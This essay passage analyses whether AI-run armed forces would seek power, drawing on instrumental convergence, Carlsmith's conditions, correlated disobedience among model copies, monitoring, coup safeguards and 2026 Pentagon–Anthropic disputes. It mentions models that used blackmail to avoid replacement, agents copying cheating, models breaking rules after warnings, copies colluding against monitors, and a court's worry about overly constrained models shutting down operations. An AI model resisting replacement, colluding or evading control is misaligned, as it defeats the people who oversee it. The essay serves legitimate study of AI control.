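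Parliaments also need to know what they are paying for. Japan's Finance Ministry could strike out individual items because it knew what things cost, and Marshall could judge for himself which of his planners' figures Congress would accept. If one AI system drafts the war plans, estimates their cost and audits the results, civilians will depend on that system's information to judge how far they can limit it. They may also depend on it for defence. A minister can dismiss a general because another general is ready to take over. If nobody else can run the force, switching off the system leaves the country undefended, so a threat to do so is hard to believe in a crisis.

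Civilians could use other AI systems to check the one running the force. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on controlling advanced AI, expects that restricting an extremely capable agent will take a great deal of work by AI systems of roughly similar ability, which might cooperate with the agent instead. But he adds that much of this work, such as searching code for backdoors, can be done by systems without long-term aims. A parliamentary budget office could plausibly use narrow tools of that kind to check a force's estimates, and the tools would have little reason to collude with the force.

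### Rival services and copies of one model

Rivalry between services did not reliably keep forces small. The Navy's high figure in May 1945 led the War Department's staff to double their own, and Japan's army and navy each emphasized the threat from the enemy that justified its budget. A unified AI-run force would have no rival service, so it would lack this source of growth.

Divisions within a military are more useful when part of it disobeys, because the government can send loyal troops against the rest, as Argentina's did against the mutineers of 1990. If every unit ran copies of the same model, there might be no loyal troops to send, because whatever led one copy to disobey would probably affect the others. Carlsmith notes that if one copy is unsafe, the others are likely to be unsafe too, and that copies are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals. Copies wouldn't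 necessarily disobey together, since each might want power only for itself, and people can monitor or block communication between them. But even without communicating, they might disobey together because each could predict what the rest would do.

Suppose a country has three armed forces and any AI model has a 10 percent chance of being disobedient. If all three forces use the same model, there is a 10 percent chance that they all disobey. If each force uses a different model and the models' faults are unrelated, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one force disobeys rises to 27 percent. Most governments should accept the higher risk of a small mutiny to reduce the risk of losing control completely, because they can recover from a small mutiny if the other forces stay loyal.

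The assumption that the faults are unrelated is optimistic. Carlsmith expects some correlation even between models from different companies, because the companies use similar training methods. The Pentagon can at least choose among several suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes its relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as intimate. But buying from four companies gives little protection if one company's model ends up directing most of the weapons.

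### Careers, beliefs and punishment

An AI-run force would lack some of the human reasons for growth. An AI system has no rank to gain and no pension to protect, so Tocqueville's link between promotion and a larger army does not apply to it. It would also have no officers who got rich by smuggling oil. If Van Evera is right that careers are a main reason militaries want to expand, an AI-run force should be less inclined to expand than a human one. It might also give up old weapons more easily than the Royal Air Force gave up its preference for bombers, because it would have no pilots whose standing depended on those weapons.

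Posen's argument from uncertainty would still apply, because it does not depend on who does the planning. The people around the force might also still have career motives to expand it. Companies that sell AI by the hour earn more from a larger force, and the remaining human commanders may still gain standing from having more drones. In that case people would request growth, as they do now.

An AI system's habits can change much faster than those of an officer corps. French generals held a low opinion of short-service conscripts for decades, even when it led them to misjudge a German invasion. A company can retrain a model in months, and Anthropic's successive models left their test environment far less often than the first did. A government could in principle specify an AI-run force that treats its authorized size as settled and prefers to be no larger than the job requires, which no parliament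 has ever been able to order of its generals.

Being able to change a force quickly also helps a government with bad intentions. In the 1930s, the Japanese officers who wanted expansion took years to push aside colleagues like Ugaki, who had abolished four divisions. A leader who controlled the training of an AI-run force could remove its inhibitions between two elections, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. Beliefs that come from training may also be unstable, since agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheating from their teammates.

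Of the restraints on human forces, punishment would probably change the most. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that AI agents lack the fear of being held personally liable afterwards, which deters many officials. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden but not an AI agent that does the same, because American law does not treat the agent as a person. A state with strong legal immunity may owe the prisoner nothing either.

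By Feaver's reasoning, an agent that faces no penalty will disobey for any gain, and better monitoring will not deter it. Monitoring can still prevent disobedience if people notice a forbidden action in time to stop it. People can record nearly everything an AI agent does, which is closer monitoring than any army has kept on its colonels.

Threatening to retrain or replace a disobedient system could deter it, but only if it has aims it wants to keep, like the models that resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. A system without such aims is hard to punish, but it also has less to gain from a larger force. The worst case would be a system with ambitious aims and good reason to expect that nobody can punish it.

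### When more power is worth having

Without human motives such as pride or the desire for a pension, the remaining reason to expect an AI-run force to seek power is instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state precisely how much it predicts. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of chances of outcomes, and considers an agent that has goals we know nothing about. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra abilities would help with any goal, as money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

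Real choices seldom look like that, since taking one path usually closes off another. Suppose four outcomes are possible, and an agent must choose between two positions, A and B, and then make one more decision. The table gives the chance of a good outcome, if the agent decides well, for an agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes and for one that wants a single outcome. The third row adds a position of near-absolute power.

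| Position | Next decision | Happy with three outcomes | Wants one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rule out one outcome; the rest are equally likely | 100% | 33% |
| B | Favour one outcome, which gets a chance of 1/2; the others get 1/6 each | 83% | 50% |
| Near-absolute power | Choose one outcome, which gets 97%; the others get 1% each | 99% | 97% |

The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B, so we cannot say which position is more powerful, or which one an unknown agent will choose, without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney uses a tree of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices. A force that only has to prevent an invasion roughly resembles the first agent, and one that has to conquer a particular province roughly resembles the second, so they would want different things from the same budget.

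Near-absolute power is attractive to both agents. It nearly doubles the best chance of the second, which wants one outcome, and leaves the first almost as well off as it was in A. Both would also take risks to get it from position B. If failure were worth nothing, the second would accept a risk of failure of up to 48 percent, and the first up to about 16 percent. In position A, the first would accept no risk, because it already has all it wants. This matches Tarsney's view that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their other prospects are already very good or seeking it has very serious drawbacks.

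Tarsney's result describes what to expect of an AI system when we don't know its goals. He does not claim that real systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether training will give them values that make them avoid power. The people who commission a military system should know more about its goals than his result assumes, but they would need to know a good deal to rule out a preference for power, since most goals would produce one.

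### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith argues that an AI system would seek power against its developers' wishes only if it also makes plans, acts on them consistently and considers plans that break the rules. It must care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A program with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to benefit from hacking into more computers.

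This condition applies to only some military tasks. Shooting down a missile takes minutes, but deciding what ships a navy will need in twenty years requires long-term aims, which make it useful to gather resources. A government could therefore automate much of air defence without creating a planner with such aims, and leave force planning, where Niskanen's officials lobby, to people.

Even a patient planner needs a sufficient incentive. Carlsmith compares the planner to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to lie and spend the rest of her life on the run, with an even chance of failing. In his terms, her choice depends on her satisfaction (how much she likes her present position), ambition (how much she wants the money), inhibition (how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it) and failure aversion.

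The asking model used earlier for generals and their budgets includes only ambition and failure aversion. Adding the other two factors, aversion to the methods and the value of the present position, can change the answer. An agent with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 2 expects to gain 4. If its aversion to the methods subtracts 3, the attempt is worth 1, so an agent whose present position is worth 2 should stay put. But if success is nearly certain and the agent can find a method it does not mind, the attempt is worth nearly 10, and it should go ahead.

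Classic arguments about AI takeover assume something like this last case. Carlsmith thinks a single system might reach that position if AI advances very fast, but he considers it avoidable, partly because other capable systems would exist by then. Short of that, he argues, developers can work on both what a system wants and what it can do, as societies reduce crime by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors. Armies have relied on both kinds of restraint. German officers now study their predecessors' political activism, and a parliament controls their budget.

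### Forces that never had the opportunity

No military in the historical cases had a realistic chance of near-absolute power. The American military probably came closest, between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, but the country had few of them, and from 1947 a civilian commission kept them. Argentina's generals in 2001 could perhaps have seized a bankrupt country, but they would have faced creditors, foreign governments and an angry public. All these militaries lived in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power was risky and ruled out other good things. Tarsney writes that in such a world, instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative about how an agent will behave.

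Sweden and postwar Japan had limited opportunities to expand, so we would expect their restraint whether or not instrumental convergence holds for agents with better opportunities. Their restraint is therefore not evidence that a force able to overpower every rival would leave its rivals alone. The military governments that raised their own budgets are not evidence against this either, because their opportunities were also limited.

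The human record is more relevant to weaker AI-run forces. A force that controls one country's drones, and faces other countries' forces and ordinary police, would be roughly like a powerful army today. The evidence that armies usually defend what they have, and sometimes ask for more, applies to it fairly well, except for motives that depend on careers. That evidence becomes a worse guide as the force gets closer to being able to overcome everyone else. Governments therefore have good reason to keep any one force from becoming that strong, however it has behaved so far.

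### Building restraint in

If punishment and reluctance no longer hold a force back, its designers could try to make it refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes government work should be "law-following," meaning loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They would place legal duties directly on the agents and bar any agent that has not proved rigorously law-abiding from certain government roles, much as American law keeps some offenders out of the armed forces.

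"Law-Following AI" contrasts an agent that behaves as though the law imposes an obligation, regardless of the odds of getting caught, with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its employer into trouble. Feaver's officers are similar to the henchman in that they weigh detection and punishment. Older schemes for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, but present AI systems can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language.

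The proposal's effect on military growth would depend on the law. A law-following force would keep to a limit like Japan's if parliament wrote it into law, and would refuse to help stage a coup. But lobbying for a bigger budget is legal, and so is exaggerating a threat in most circumstances. The American airmen who demanded 70 groups broke no law. The proposal would therefore enforce restraint that civilians had already chosen, without reducing the force's drive to grow. It would also protect less against a government that could change the law first.

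The harder problem may be technical. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, examines whether its legal ideas are sound and whether aligning AI with the law is feasible. The recent tests of AI agents give some reason to doubt that it is, since several models broke rules they had just recognized, even after explicit warnings. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls law-following agents a "plausibly desirable" form of technology, a more cautious description than the original article's.

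In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar proposed safeguards against coups. They worried mainly that a small group could seize power using AI systems that either obey it openly or have been trained to be secretly loyal to it. They recommended rules that forbid AI systems to assist in a coup, audits of models, training data and training code to find hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model. For armed forces, they wanted governments to buy AI systems from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of them to stage a coup.

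The last two rules would restore a check that human armies have by default. A general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade other officers, and some of them may report him. Dividing command over AI systems among many people would mean he again needs others to cooperate. But it also slows decisions, and a government that expects to fight at machine speed may not accept the delay. The rules are also better suited to restraining ambitious humans than an ambitious AI system, which could ignore the division of command if the same system served under every commander.

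### Who sets the limits in 2026

The most public dispute over built-in limits has been about how the American military may use AI, not how large the military may grow. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain.

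Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued designations against Anthropic under two different laws, and by September the courts had disagreed about them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against one of the designations and called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not punish the company for its terms, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

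On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. After the ruling, it said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

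The majority's worry is reasonable, and it applies to any restraint inside a weapon. Soldiers who refuse an unlawful order may also refuse a lawful one by mistake. Armies accept that risk because they have no other kind of soldier, but they can choose what kind of AI to use. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits as a defect and changed suppliers. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already left Anthropic. A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early deployments of leading models tuned for military use.

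Anthropic's limits also went further than a law-following system would, because the dispute was about uses the Pentagon considered lawful. A company that withholds a lawful use takes part of the decision about how to use the armed forces away from elected leaders. That is a fair objection to relying on suppliers for restraint, but it depends on lawmakers having decided which uses of military AI are acceptable. If they have not, allowing "every lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the military and its minister, the people whom civilian control was partly meant to restrain. Europe's main AI law does not settle the matter either, because it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes. A European parliament that wanted its country's military AI to refuse certain orders would probably have to put that into national law or the purchase contract.
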